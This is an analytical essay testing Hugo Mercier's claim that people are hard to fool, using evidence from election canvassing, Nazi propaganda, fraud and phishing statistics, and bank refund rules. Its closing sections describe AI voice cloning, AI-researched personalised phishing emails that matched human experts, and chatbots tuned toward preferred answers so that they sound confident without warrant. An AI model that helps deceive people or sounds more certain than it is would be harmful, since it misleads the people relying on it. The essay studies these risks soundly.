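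A listener who could tell honest strangers from cheats would do better still. Selection would favour that ability if its drawbacks were small and people met enough cheats for it to matter. The case for evolved vigilance depends on both of these assumptions about past conditions. Reed warblers also benefit on average from feeding whatever begs in their nest, because most of the chicks are their own, but cuckoos still exploit them.

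Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, compared modern persuasion to junk food. Mercier replied that even overweight people exceed the calories they need by only about 10 per cent, which he finds surprisingly little given how much cheap food surrounds them. But a surplus that size, kept up for years, is enough to make someone overweight. Small errors in what people believe could add up in the same way, so we cannot tell from the evolutionary argument how people cope with mass media, let alone AI systems.

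### What people check, and what happens when they can't

Mercier argues that people first compare a claim with what they already believe. A report of an elephant in the garden, for example, clashes with what most people know about elephants and gardens. People can still accept a claim that fails this check if the speaker offers an argument they can follow, or if they have reason to trust the speaker.

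Trust depends on the speaker's competence and benevolence. People judge competence partly by whether the speaker was in a position to know and partly by past success, so someone who has repaired a friend's computer will probably be asked for help with the next fault. They judge benevolence by what the speaker stands to gain. A brother's advice to fold at poker is not trustworthy, because he wins if the other player loses. On most other subjects he has reason to be honest, because lying would damage a valuable relationship.

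These checks make people somewhat conservative. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then see the estimate of someone equally well informed, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. Moving halfway would make better use of the information. When people can explain to each other how they know, the better-informed person tends to have more influence.

Passengers can judge a poster on an underground train by almost nothing except its plausibility. It has no room for a proper argument, they know little about the advertiser's competence, and the advertiser's motive is obvious. Mercier therefore expects them to accept the message if it fits what they already think and otherwise to ignore it. *Not Born Yesterday* likewise argues that people who are tired or distracted stop changing their minds, which is nearly the opposite of what Gilbert concluded from interrupting students.

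Mercier's examples are subliminal advertising, which he says rests on invented results, and the attempted indoctrination of prisoners during the Korean War. Captors beat the prisoners, starved them, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours. Very few claimed to have converted, and Mercier says those few did so to end the abuse. But the prisoners had good reason to distrust their captors, so their resistance is little evidence of how a tired person would respond to a voice they like.

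In principle, people who reject a claim should keep the belief they already had. Someone who thinks the Nile is 5,000 miles long may ignore a person who says 3,000, but has no reason to move to 6,000. Psychologists have nevertheless reported "backfire" effects, in which beliefs move away from the evidence presented. In the best-known experiment, conservatives in the United States became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction that said it had not. Mercier knows of at least two such results, compared with dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which good evidence moved people in the right direction, though often not very far.

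Mercier argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that open vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with what they already believe. *Book Review*, a critique of *Not Born Yesterday* on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, objects that the same rule makes people easy to persuade of claims that fit their beliefs, and that deceivers can exploit this. It is also often unclear whether an error reflects stubbornness or credulity. Mercier points out that people who think an election was stolen have usually heard the correct account and rejected it. They have also accepted a false account, generally from someone else.

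Mercier concedes that people can overlook a common source. If ten acquaintances agree, they seem to provide ten pieces of evidence, although all ten may have heard the claim from the same person. Beliefs passed from one generation to the next can seem well supported for this reason, since everyone a child trusts appears to have reached the same conclusion. In economists' models, such agreement snowballs as each person copies the ones before. Mercier says that in experiments it often does not, because enough pigheaded people go their own way.

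Obedience to authority is weaker evidence of trust than it may seem. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, about 60 per cent of participants appeared willing to give a stranger the strongest electric shocks. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that many participants suspected a trick, and that those who did were the most likely to continue to the end. Wiblin says that about a quarter of those who had no doubts did so. The experimenter also had to argue with reluctant participants about the importance of the research. A quarter is still a lot of people, but the 60 per cent includes some who complied because they did not believe what the experimenter told them.

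### Knocking on voters' doors

Election campaigns allow a cleaner test, because campaigners choose their own messages and targets while researchers can randomly decide who receives them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 40 existing field experiments from the United States and added nine of their own. Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of about zero on whom people voted for. Their best guess from the existing experiments is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they think the evidence could support is one in 175.

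Few of the earlier studies had measured the effect of face-to-face conversation precisely, so Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then talked about the candidates' records on that issue. To measure the effect, the organisation first recruited voters into online surveys on many topics. Canvassers later delivered either the political message or a placebo message to those who answered the door, and both groups completed further surveys. Nearly all of these studies also found no effect on the vote on election day.

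Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain these results, though political scientists have often explained small effects that way. An opposing campaign did not know which households the researchers had assigned to which message, so it could not have targeted its reply at one group.

Campaigns did persuade people in other circumstances. Contact many months before a general election had an immediate effect of about three percentage points, after Kalla and Broockman excluded one study with unusual results. Only two of the existing studies measured whether the effect lasted, and in both it faded. Campaigns also had clear effects in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the end of a general election campaign, voters have taken in all the information they care to retain, and most know which party they prefer.

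If so, the results support Mercier less directly than they seem to. A voter who has heard it all before can ignore a canvasser without assessing whether the canvasser is right. The experiments also measured votes or opinions of candidates, not belief in a particular claim. A loyal Republican could accept everything a canvasser says about a Democrat's record on wages and still vote Republican. The average effect of television and online advertising also looks like zero, but Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on those.

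An average near zero may also conceal a few people who respond strongly. If contact changes the vote of a share s of people by an average of e, and that of everyone else by r, then

average effect = s × e + (1 − s) × r

Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voter responded, and then concentrated on them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting guided by polls, experience and intuition (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017). An average effect of one voter in 800 is 0.125 votes per 100. If responsive voters shifted by 5.6 points and nobody else shifted, they would be only about 2 per cent of the people contacted. They could be more numerous if the same message put other voters off. The two figures come from different studies, so the calculation is only illustrative.

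Kalla and Broockman found that this kind of targeting worked in some elections but not others. They found no clear evidence that any type of voter is persuadable in general, and data on voters could not easily replace the expensive early experiments. The objection that averages hide large effects is therefore correct, but campaigns can make little use of those effects until someone finds a cheap way to identify the responsive people.

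Mercier interprets fake news similarly. He estimates that it makes up no more than 2 or 3 per cent of the information that circulates on social networks, and says that politically extreme people who already agree with it read most of it. On this view, partisans seek out false stories because of what they already believe. Fake news may still make these readers more confident or more active, which counting changed minds would not measure.

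### Radio and schooling in Nazi Germany

American voters hear from both sides, but in Germany the government controlled political broadcasting. In 1929 the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured it, and it kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the radio carried Nazi propaganda. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013) compared places with better and worse radio reception, which they estimated from the terrain and the transmitters' position and power.

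| Election | Political broadcasts during the campaign | Nazi share of the vote | Estimated share without radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1930 | For the government, with the Nazis excluded | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis, for five weeks | 43.9% | 41.0% |

The broadcasts appear to have helped whichever side controlled them. The Nazis gained 2.9 percentage points from radio in five weeks, about a quarter of their gain since the previous election in November. They also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings, but these measures were not confined to places with good reception. The study is not a randomised experiment, so places with good reception could have differed in other ways, but Adena and colleagues checked that radio made no difference to outcomes from before political broadcasting began.

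An effect of 2.9 points is more than twenty times as large as one voter in 800. The comparison is loose, since a radio station broadcasts every day and a canvasser calls once. But the difference also fits Kalla and Broockman's explanation, because many German listeners had no rival station to correct what they heard. Mercier is right that propaganda did not create most of the Nazi vote, but a few points can matter a lot in a close contest.

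Once the Nazis had consolidated their rule, the effect of radio depended on an area's history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues looked at antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and at deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. Radio increased both overall, most strongly in places with a long history of antisemitism, measured by pogroms during the Black Death or by votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924. Radio reduced both where antisemitism had historically been low despite a sizeable Jewish community.

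Adena and colleagues argue that the propaganda did more than tell existing antisemites that they could act without punishment. In some towns it made people less willing to denounce their neighbours, which such a signal would not have done. They suggest that listeners who disbelieved the message came to think worse of the regime. A sign stimulus should produce much the same response wherever it appears, but the response to this propaganda reversed depending on the audience's prior attitudes. That is strong evidence against a response unaffected by other knowledge, at least for messages to adults.

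Children who grew up under Nazi rule are harder for Mercier to explain. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted people as committed antisemites if they chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three hostile statements, such as that Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites by this measure, more than double the share among people born in either the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, they estimated the gap between the 1930s generation and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points.

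The figure is low for people born in the 1920s, even though they spent more of their youth under the Nazis, because extreme men were missing from those surveyed. The group's average attitudes were more hostile than those of other generations, and its women included more committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think that many of the extreme men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which suffered very high casualties, and had died before the survey.

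Earlier prejudice again made a difference. Voigtländer and Voth recorded how many votes each district had given to antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Their estimates imply that, in a town where those parties had received no votes, people born in the 1930s were 4.3 points more likely to be committed antisemites than other residents. If the parties had received 10 per cent, the gap was about 8.3 points. Propaganda thus worked best on prepared ground, as Mercier would expect. But it also worked without much preparation, since 4.3 points is roughly the share of committed antisemites in the whole country. (The calculation counts towns without an antisemitic candidate as having no antisemitic votes, so a few of them may have been less tolerant than they look.)

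Voigtländer and Voth attribute the effect mainly to schools and the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Local differences in radio subscriptions, cinema seats and party membership did not predict which towns had the largest increases. The findings on radio concern how people voted and acted at the time, so they are compatible with this result. But the case for schooling is partly an argument by elimination, because every child went to school and there was no unschooled group for comparison. The youngest people in the 1930s generation were six when the war ended, and their parents, or their experience of the war and its aftermath, could account for some of the difference.

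If schooling was responsible, open vigilance can explain why it worked. Teachers, youth leaders and textbooks agreed, a child had good reason to trust most of them, and few adults dared to disagree openly. The agreement looked independent but came from one source, a weakness Mercier admits. A government that controls all of a child's sources can therefore mislead the child even when these checks are working. The results are harder to reconcile with the broader claim that mass persuasion nearly always fails. They also suggest that later experience only partly corrects such beliefs, because these people had spent half a century in a country that officially rejected what they had learned.

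### Beliefs that people only profess

Many religions make claims that outsiders find incredible, and many societies have had sorcerers, shamans or secret societies that gained from other people's belief in their powers. Traditions of Conflict describes blacksmith clans among the Mande people of West Africa. Nearly everyone believes the clans' members have a dangerous spiritual power, and the clans often work hard to encourage this belief, partly because it keeps outsiders from taking up their trade. Clan members generally believe in the power themselves, so they are not simply lying.

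The same review argues that vigilance may have made deception more elaborate. It draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who thinks shamans compete to convince people that they can influence events nobody controls, by acting in ways that make them seem more than human. Clients who demand evidence would then favour the most impressive performer. They would be checking competence, but with a cue of very low validity, because an impressive performance doesn't indicate whether the shaman can bring rain. The review also argues that the failures of modern mass media are poor evidence about evolved abilities, since humans evolved to deal with people they met.

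Mercier answers cases like these mainly by distinguishing *intuitive* from *reflective* beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception, simple inference or ordinary testimony, and people act on them without further thought. If Mercier's wife says she will be at home tonight, he plans his evening accordingly. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little effect on what they do. For example, Mercier is certain that the Earth is moving rapidly through space, but this belief doesn't make him feel motion sick.

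Conspiracy theories best show the difference between beliefs that guide how people act and beliefs that have little effect on what they do. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents is afraid and keeps quiet, or contacts a journalist anonymously. People who say the CIA organised the 11 September 2001 attacks announce it in public, although an agency that ruthless would presumably silence them. In Pakistan, where many people think the security services do commit such crimes, nobody holds conferences about it. Similarly, Christians who believe that a sin could bring eternal punishment commit minor sins anyway, and people who say God knows everything at once may still picture him attending to one prayer after another.

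Professing an absurd belief can also be useful. Mercier thinks that people usually join a religious group because they like its members or activities, and adopt the doctrine later. A recruit to an extremist movement may say something outrageous to show that no other group would now accept them. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer calls this burning bridges. On this account, a North Korean official who announced that former leader Kim Jong Il could teleport was competing with other flatterers by being willing to look ridiculous. Mercier admits that these explanations are hypothetical.

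In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Mercier whether this argument was a bait-and-switch, since it seems to excuse false beliefs by reclassifying them. Mercier said the point was fair. He answered that people check a claim more carefully when a mistake would harm them, so they are careless about beliefs that have no consequences for them. He also accepts that such beliefs can seriously harm others. Fear of nuclear power does almost no harm to an individual voter, but in his view it contributed to closures that led to thousands of deaths from coal pollution.

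This reply preserves the claim about individuals but makes it less important. Germans who denounced a Jewish neighbour risked little themselves, and the neighbour could die as a result. Someone who wants to influence an election, a policy or the treatment of a minority may succeed even if people hold a belief carelessly and act on it only when the harm falls on others.

### Bloodletting and other costly mistakes

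Medicine is a better test, because patients risk their own health. When George Washington had a throat infection in 1799, the best doctors available took about two and a half litres of his blood, roughly half of an adult's total, and he died. Historians often trace bloodletting to the prestige of Galen and other ancient physicians, which would make it a disastrous case of trust in authority.

Mercier replies that about a third of the world's cultures have practised some form of bloodletting, and that many had never heard of Galen. When people are ill, it seems natural to try to get something bad out of the body by bleeding, vomiting or sweating. The theories came later, as rival physicians needed to explain a treatment their patients already found sensible. Most people recover from most illnesses anyway, so bloodletting often seemed to work, and patients had little bad experience to learn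 from.

This is a convincing account of why bloodletting was so common, but it does not fully rule out misplaced trust among patients. A vague feeling that illness should come out does not explain why anyone would remove half of a man's blood. Washington relied on his doctors for that. Mercier similarly concedes that marketing influences which ineffective modern remedies people choose, though he thinks the demand for some treatment comes first. That influence may be what harms a patient who chooses a useless remedy over an effective one.

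Mercier treats vaccine hesitancy in the same way. Every country has people who distrust vaccines, but their reasons vary. In Britain two centuries ago, people feared that the smallpox vaccine would turn them into cows. Since then, others have blamed vaccines for autism or sterility. Mercier infers that the unease comes first, because putting something related to a disease into a healthy baby seems wrong, and that the rumours only justify it. This explains why every country has doubters, but not why some countries, including his own, have more of them. Rumours or distrust of the authorities could help to account for that difference.

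### Could a case of gullibility count against him?

Wiblin proposed three conditions for a real counterexample: a meaningful number of people must have been persuaded of something false, they must act on it in ways that harm them, and they must have been able to discover the mistake with a few hours of sensible research. He suggested day trading, multilevel marketing, astrology and ineffective medicine as candidates.

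Mercier had an answer for each, though he stressed that he did not know the data for several of them. Day traders are gamblers who did not need persuading. People who sell products through multilevel marketing may lose only a little money and enjoy the company. Most readers of horoscopes treat them as entertainment and would not leave a good partner because of one. Some people ruin themselves by gambling because any rewarding activity will attract a few people far too strongly, which does not mean that the underlying mechanism is faulty.

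Each answer is plausible, but together they leave very little that could count as gullibility. A false belief that people don't act on is classed as only reflective, and if they do act on it, perhaps they already wanted to, or they lost less by it than it seems, or they are unusual. The reasoning also risks being circular. If beliefs count as reflective because people don't act on them, the claim that people seldom act on absurd reflective beliefs is true by definition and can't be tested.

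The philosophical paper *Belief* objects to accounts, including Mercier's, that reduce belief to mechanisms such as vigilance. It holds that people are remarkably gullible yet can reject information that is implausible or comes from a dubious source. This seems to describe the German evidence better than either extreme, since the same broadcasts persuaded listeners in some towns and repelled those in others.

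The distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs can still be useful if researchers apply it before they know how a case turns out. Fear is one possible sign of intuitive belief, as with the employee who has seen the shredded documents. Researchers could ask people how worried they are about a supposed conspiracy, or what they would pay to avoid it, and use the answers to predict who will act. If people with no sign of intuitive belief regularly spent their savings because of a stranger's claim, that would be strong evidence against Mercier's account.

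Mercier acknowledges a few cases that count against his view. He has never found a good explanation for the popularity of homoeopathy in France. In *Not Born Yesterday*, he asked readers to explain why people in thirteenth-century France thought that a preserved umbilical cord would help them win a lawsuit, and nobody has sent him a convincing answer.

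## Fraud, and the institutions that check it

It would count against Mercier's account if strangers could regularly talk people out of their savings, and the official fraud figures seem to show that they can. Americans reported losing about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024 and the highest total on record, according to the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency. About $3.5 billion of that went to impostors, such as people posing as a bank or a government office, and paying an impostor is a clear case of reliance.

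### How many people pay

Total losses are a poor measure of credulity. They depend on how many people scammers reach (N), the share who pay (p) and the average amount each of them pays (m):

total losses = N × p × m

Of the factors that determine total fraud losses, only the success rate of scams reflects how readily people believe scammers, and it also depends on how good the scams are. Part of the growth in losses in 2025 came from a higher average loss per victim. An FTC official pointed to a sharp increase in reported losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

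Total losses had also risen by a quarter in 2024, but that year the FTC received about as many reports as in 2023, and the share of people filing reports who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The average loss must therefore have fallen by about a tenth. Scammers may have persuaded more of the people they reached, or people who had lost money may have become more likely to report it.

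Surveys of the general public also reach people who never report fraud. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026) estimates that 2.7 per cent of people experienced a scam in 2024–25, down from 3.1 per cent a year earlier. That estimate includes anyone who followed a link or asked the scammer for more information, so it overstates how many paid. Yet Australians' total scam losses rose by 7.8 per cent in 2025, to A$2.18 billion, according to the Sarawak Tribune's *Scam losses in Australia rise despite fewer reports in 2025* (2026). The two periods only partly overlap, but losses can evidently rise while fewer people respond to scams.

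In Britain, the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) asked about authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Thirty-six per cent of adults said scammers had targeted them, and 17 per cent said they had fallen victim. The figures were 26 and 2 per cent for scammers posing as a business, and 11 and 9 per cent for purchase fraud.

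People are probably not as bad at spotting fake sellers as that last pair suggests. Someone who scrolls past a fake advertisement never finds out it was fake, so most people who know they have met a fraudulent seller paid one. A phone call from someone pretending to be a bank is easier to recognise as attempted fraud. In an older survey of England and Wales, described by Tech Monitor, 3 per cent of people targeted by phishing messages, which imitate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or other information, clicked a link or replied. About 11 per cent of those gave away personal information, or roughly one in 300 of the people targeted.

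A few large losses have a big effect on the total. According to the Office for National Statistics, among frauds in England and Wales in which victims lost money in the year to March 2025, 70 per cent involved losses of less than £250 and 1 per cent involved losses of £10,000 or more. In a hundred such frauds, one large case could exceed the seventy smallest combined, which would total less than £17,500. The victim and the offender had no contact in 79 per cent of all fraud incidents. A thief who uses stolen card details, for example, does not have to persuade the cardholder of anything.

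### What scammers have to prevent

Scammers who do use persuasion often say that there is no time to lose, claim to represent an organisation people normally obey, and give the victim a reason not to discuss the matter with anyone. The FTC reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The victim then moves money to "protect" it, and may keep doing so until none is left.

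Scammers work hard to stop victims from waiting until tomorrow, ringing the bank or asking a relative. They would have little reason to do so if such checks rarely changed anyone's mind. An experimenter who sets off a stickleback's attack with a red-bellied model does not have to rush the fish or keep it away from others. This difference counts against the idea that an official tone is a releaser that sets off obedience in much the same way, though it could be one. A victim who moves money to a supposedly safe account may also be reasoning well from a false premise, because moving it would be sensible if thieves really were emptying the old one.

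Fear might still work more directly, by making people obey before they think of checking. If scams trigger a fixed response in this way, a pause or a second opinion should rescue few victims, whereas it should rescue many if scams succeed by preventing checks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on which phishing messages work. It analyses a trial in which UC San Diego Health, a medical organisation in California, sent 19,789 employees a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. Two of the emails were about a problem with the employee's account or password, and less than 2 per cent of recipients clicked the link in each. The link was clicked by 30.8 per cent of recipients in an email about a change to the holiday policy, and by 27.7 per cent in one about the dress code.

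If alarm were the trigger, the account warnings should have done better. Employees have probably learned to associate such warnings with phishing, whereas a notice about holidays looks like ordinary office business and passes a check for plausibility. But the trial did not vary urgency alone, since the emails differed in many other ways. Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than sending someone money.

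### Whether people learn from being fooled

The San Diego trial also examined whether falling for a test email made people more careful. The organisation randomly assigned employees to five groups. In one, people who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four, they learned that the email was a test and saw training. The training was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email they had just fallen for. The table shows the share of people who clicked for six of the ten emails.

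| Subject of the email | Group without training | Range across the four training groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |

Across all ten emails, the training groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Ho and colleagues estimated that the training groups' odds of clicking were 0.905 times those of the untrained group, after adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures. The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did.

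This comparison comes close to testing whether bad experience changes a response, because people who saw the error message had no reason to think anyone had fooled them. But the average understates the effect on people who learned they had been fooled. Employees saw training only after clicking, and the share who had clicked at least once grew from 10 per cent in the first month to 56 per cent in the eighth, so only about 30 per cent of a training group had seen any training before a typical later email. If they account for the whole difference, their own click rate fell by roughly five or six points. That is a real improvement, though many of them would still have clicked on the holiday email.

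More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Among employees assigned interactive exercises, those who had completed one had 19 per cent lower odds of later failing, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Among those shown a page of advice, each further page completed went with 18.5 per cent higher odds of failing, perhaps partly because only people who keep clicking can complete several. The separate mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference, however recently employees had taken it.

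Other trials of phishing training have also found small or negative effects. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months. Employees who saw a voluntary training page after failing a phishing test later clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 in an untrained group of about the same size. They suggest that the page may have made people overconfident in the organisation's defences. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but according to Ho and colleagues it worked no better than an email warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

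*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) includes a more encouraging result in its survey of the field, from a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff. Mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and pay attention before they react, reduced failures compared with both further training in rules and no training. If scams succeed by preventing checks, a habit of pausing should help. However, the experiment was small compared with the trials that found little benefit.

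Some people fail repeatedly. In San Diego, 26 per cent of employees clicked at least twice and 3.5 per cent at least four times. If all employees had been equally likely to fall for any given email, the click rates imply that about two-thirds would have clicked at least once and only about 1 per cent four times or more. Failures were therefore more concentrated than chance would produce, but a gullible few were not responsible for all of them, since more than half of the staff clicked at some point. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people who had failed at least five tests had to take an intensive course but continued to fail more often than their colleagues.

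Each email claimed to come from a different sender, so people who failed repeatedly were not necessarily trusting a source that had already deceived them. A scammer can change names, whereas a gull chick meets the same useless bill repeatedly. Victims' trust does seem to change when they know whom to blame. In the Payment Systems Regulator's survey, trust in social media companies fell slightly after a fraud. Victims who got their money back were more likely than other victims to say they now trusted their own bank more.

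### What happens to a suspicious bank transfer

If people learn slowly and scammers change names, it may be easier to improve what happens after someone has believed a scammer. In Britain, a check called Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account before the money is sent. This can expose someone who claims to be the tax office but has an account in a private individual's name, though it cannot show whether a correctly named person is honest.

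The bank also estimates how risky the payment is and may delay it if it looks suspicious. This gives the customer time to think, which the scammer's urgency had taken away. In the regulator's survey, 83 per cent of adults said they would accept slight delays in return for protection, although agreeing in a survey is easier than waiting when a payment seems urgent.

The bank then warns the customer, and many banks now match the warning to the type of scam they suspect. In the riskiest cases, staff speak to the customer. Bank staff call this "breaking the spell", according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned. The phrase suggests a response that other knowledge cannot change, but banks presumably hold these conversations because they expect at least some customers to listen.

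If the payment goes through anyway, a rule introduced in October 2024 requires the banks to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it share the cost equally. Receiving banks, which previously paid nothing in most cases, now have a reason to close accounts that collect stolen money. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse to refund a careless customer unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for that customer to resist.

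Frontier Economics estimates that monthly losses to the scams it measured were 21 per cent lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The five firms whose accounts had received the most stolen money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent.

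That pattern fits the rule having worked, but firms with unusually bad figures one year often improve the next for other reasons. Interviews with the firms strengthen the case for the rule, which one firm called "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls. But the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group, and the firms also strengthened monitoring, warnings and payment holds over the same period. The evaluation therefore cannot show how much each safeguard contributed.

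Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seem to contradict the evaluation, mainly because the two date scams differently. Seers, writing for Reuters, reported that APP losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) argues that refunds are important but are not stopping fraud. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim sends the money. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims counted in 2025 concern payments made before the rule. Because of this delay, the evaluation cannot yet show whether investment scams have declined.

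Scammers also seem to have moved some of their activity to payments the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The firms' extra costs are between £44 million and £56 million a year. If the rule caused the whole increase in international losses, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, its measured net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud would have grown without the rule.

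The evaluation found no sign that refunds made people careless. Over the first 18 months, banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). This is weak evidence, since some banks said carelessness was hard to prove, and only about a quarter of adults had heard of the rule and could have relaxed because of it. The low awareness also suggests that losses fell because the banks changed, and that customers did not have to become harder to fool.

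Australian banks have introduced a similar name check. One of them, Bankwest, reported a 43 per cent fall in its customers' scam losses in the 2026 financial year, according to Information Age's *Australians are dodging scams but losing more money* (2026). A register that stops scammers from sending text messages under other organisations' names began in the same year, so the name check may not explain the whole fall.

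### Checking on other people's behalf

A bank can notice signs of fraud that no customer could. If twelve strangers send money to an account that opened last week, each sees only their own payment, which may look normal. The bank can see all twelve payments and when the account was opened.

Sperber and colleagues argue that when vigilant people deal with one another, they are likely to produce social mechanisms for vigilance as well as psychological ones. Reputation is the simplest of the social mechanisms. A customer cheated by a builder can warn the neighbours, who then learn about the builder without being cheated themselves. Peer review sends a scientific claim to people who know enough to find mistakes that most readers could not. A court lets each side question the other's witnesses and can punish those who lie.

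Such arrangements let people trust sensibly without checking everything themselves. A patient who knows nothing about drugs can reasonably take a prescribed one if regulators have examined the trials and can withdraw it. The patient's trust looks blind only if one ignores the regulators' work. Laboratory studies usually remove this kind of support, leaving participants to judge a stranger's face or statement with nobody to ask. They may therefore make people look more gullible than they are in ordinary life. Scam victims are in a similar position to these participants when the scammer isolates them from people who could advise them.

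However, institutions help only the people who use them. In the British survey, 49 per cent of victims who got no refund had not tried to get one. Of those who had not tried, 46 per cent said they had not realised a refund was possible and 26 per cent said they felt embarrassed. Institutions also make poor judgements. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it considered the customer careless, while others never rejected claims for that reason. Firms classed from 2 to 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable, a range that is hard to explain by differences between their customers alone.

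### Borrowed names and cloned voices

Trust in an institution also gives fraudsters a reason to impersonate it. In 2025, Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government officials. Among the business impostors, those posing as banks took the most. People have good reasons to listen when their bank reports a theft, and impostors exploit this.

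AI makes such imitation easier. Recognising a relative's voice on the telephone used to be a dependable way to tell who was calling, but software can now copy a voice from a recording. In 2025 Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. People who trust a cloned voice are using a check that served them well for most of their lives, and its cue validity has fallen without their noticing. Like the makers of artificial faces, those who clone voices don't need to exaggerate anything, because an ordinary likeness is enough.

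Written scams have improved too. In an experiment with 101 people published in late 2024, Heiding and colleagues had an AI system research each recipient online and write a personal phishing email. Fifty-four per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic ones. A scammer can now use AI to send expert-quality emails to everyone on a list, which raises N for the most effective kind of scam.

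The effect on total losses is harder to establish. Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, blames increasingly sophisticated AI-driven scams for the sharp rise in authorised push payment losses, but the rise alone does not show which tools the scammers used. Frontier Economics also expects AI to increase fraud, yet the losses it measured fell while AI tools were spreading.

Some checks work even when a voice or an email is a perfect imitation. In June 2026 the FTC and other US agencies ran a campaign called Never Ever, about things that real officials and businesses will never do. For instance, the FTC will never tell anyone to transfer money. Someone who knows this can reject the request without deciding whether the voice is real, and someone who is unsure can hang up and ring the organisation on a number they already have. Both methods require people to remember the rule during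 the call, when the scammer is doing the most to prevent it.

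## Chatbots that change people's minds

Cloned voices and fake bank emails imitate someone the victim already trusts. Most chatbots don't pretend to be anyone, and their makers usually want them to be useful, but their answers still sound like those of a knowledgeable and well-meaning adviser. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) calls a chatbot's fluency, responsiveness and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really has these qualities, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. Someone who writes clearly about a technical subject has usually had to understand it first, but a language model generates text by predicting likely next words, and its false statements read as smoothly as its true ones.

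People discount signals that obviously take little effort to produce. Any advertiser can call a product the best, and the advertiser plainly wants the money. Although the company that runs a chatbot may well have a stake in whether people believe it, Maynard argues that people don't discount the chatbot's answers in this way, because the answers look as if they took effort and the chatbot itself has no visible stake.

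Kubsch makes a related point against Mercier, who thinks that people are hard to fool. Kubsch agrees with Mercier about human speakers. A person who speaks confidently risks their reputation, has interests that listeners can take into account, and loses credibility if the confidence keeps proving unjustified. Developers train chatbots towards answers that people prefer, which makes them sound confident without facing those risks. On this view, people's vigilance still works, but it relies on cues that chatbots give without the risks that make those cues informative in human speakers.

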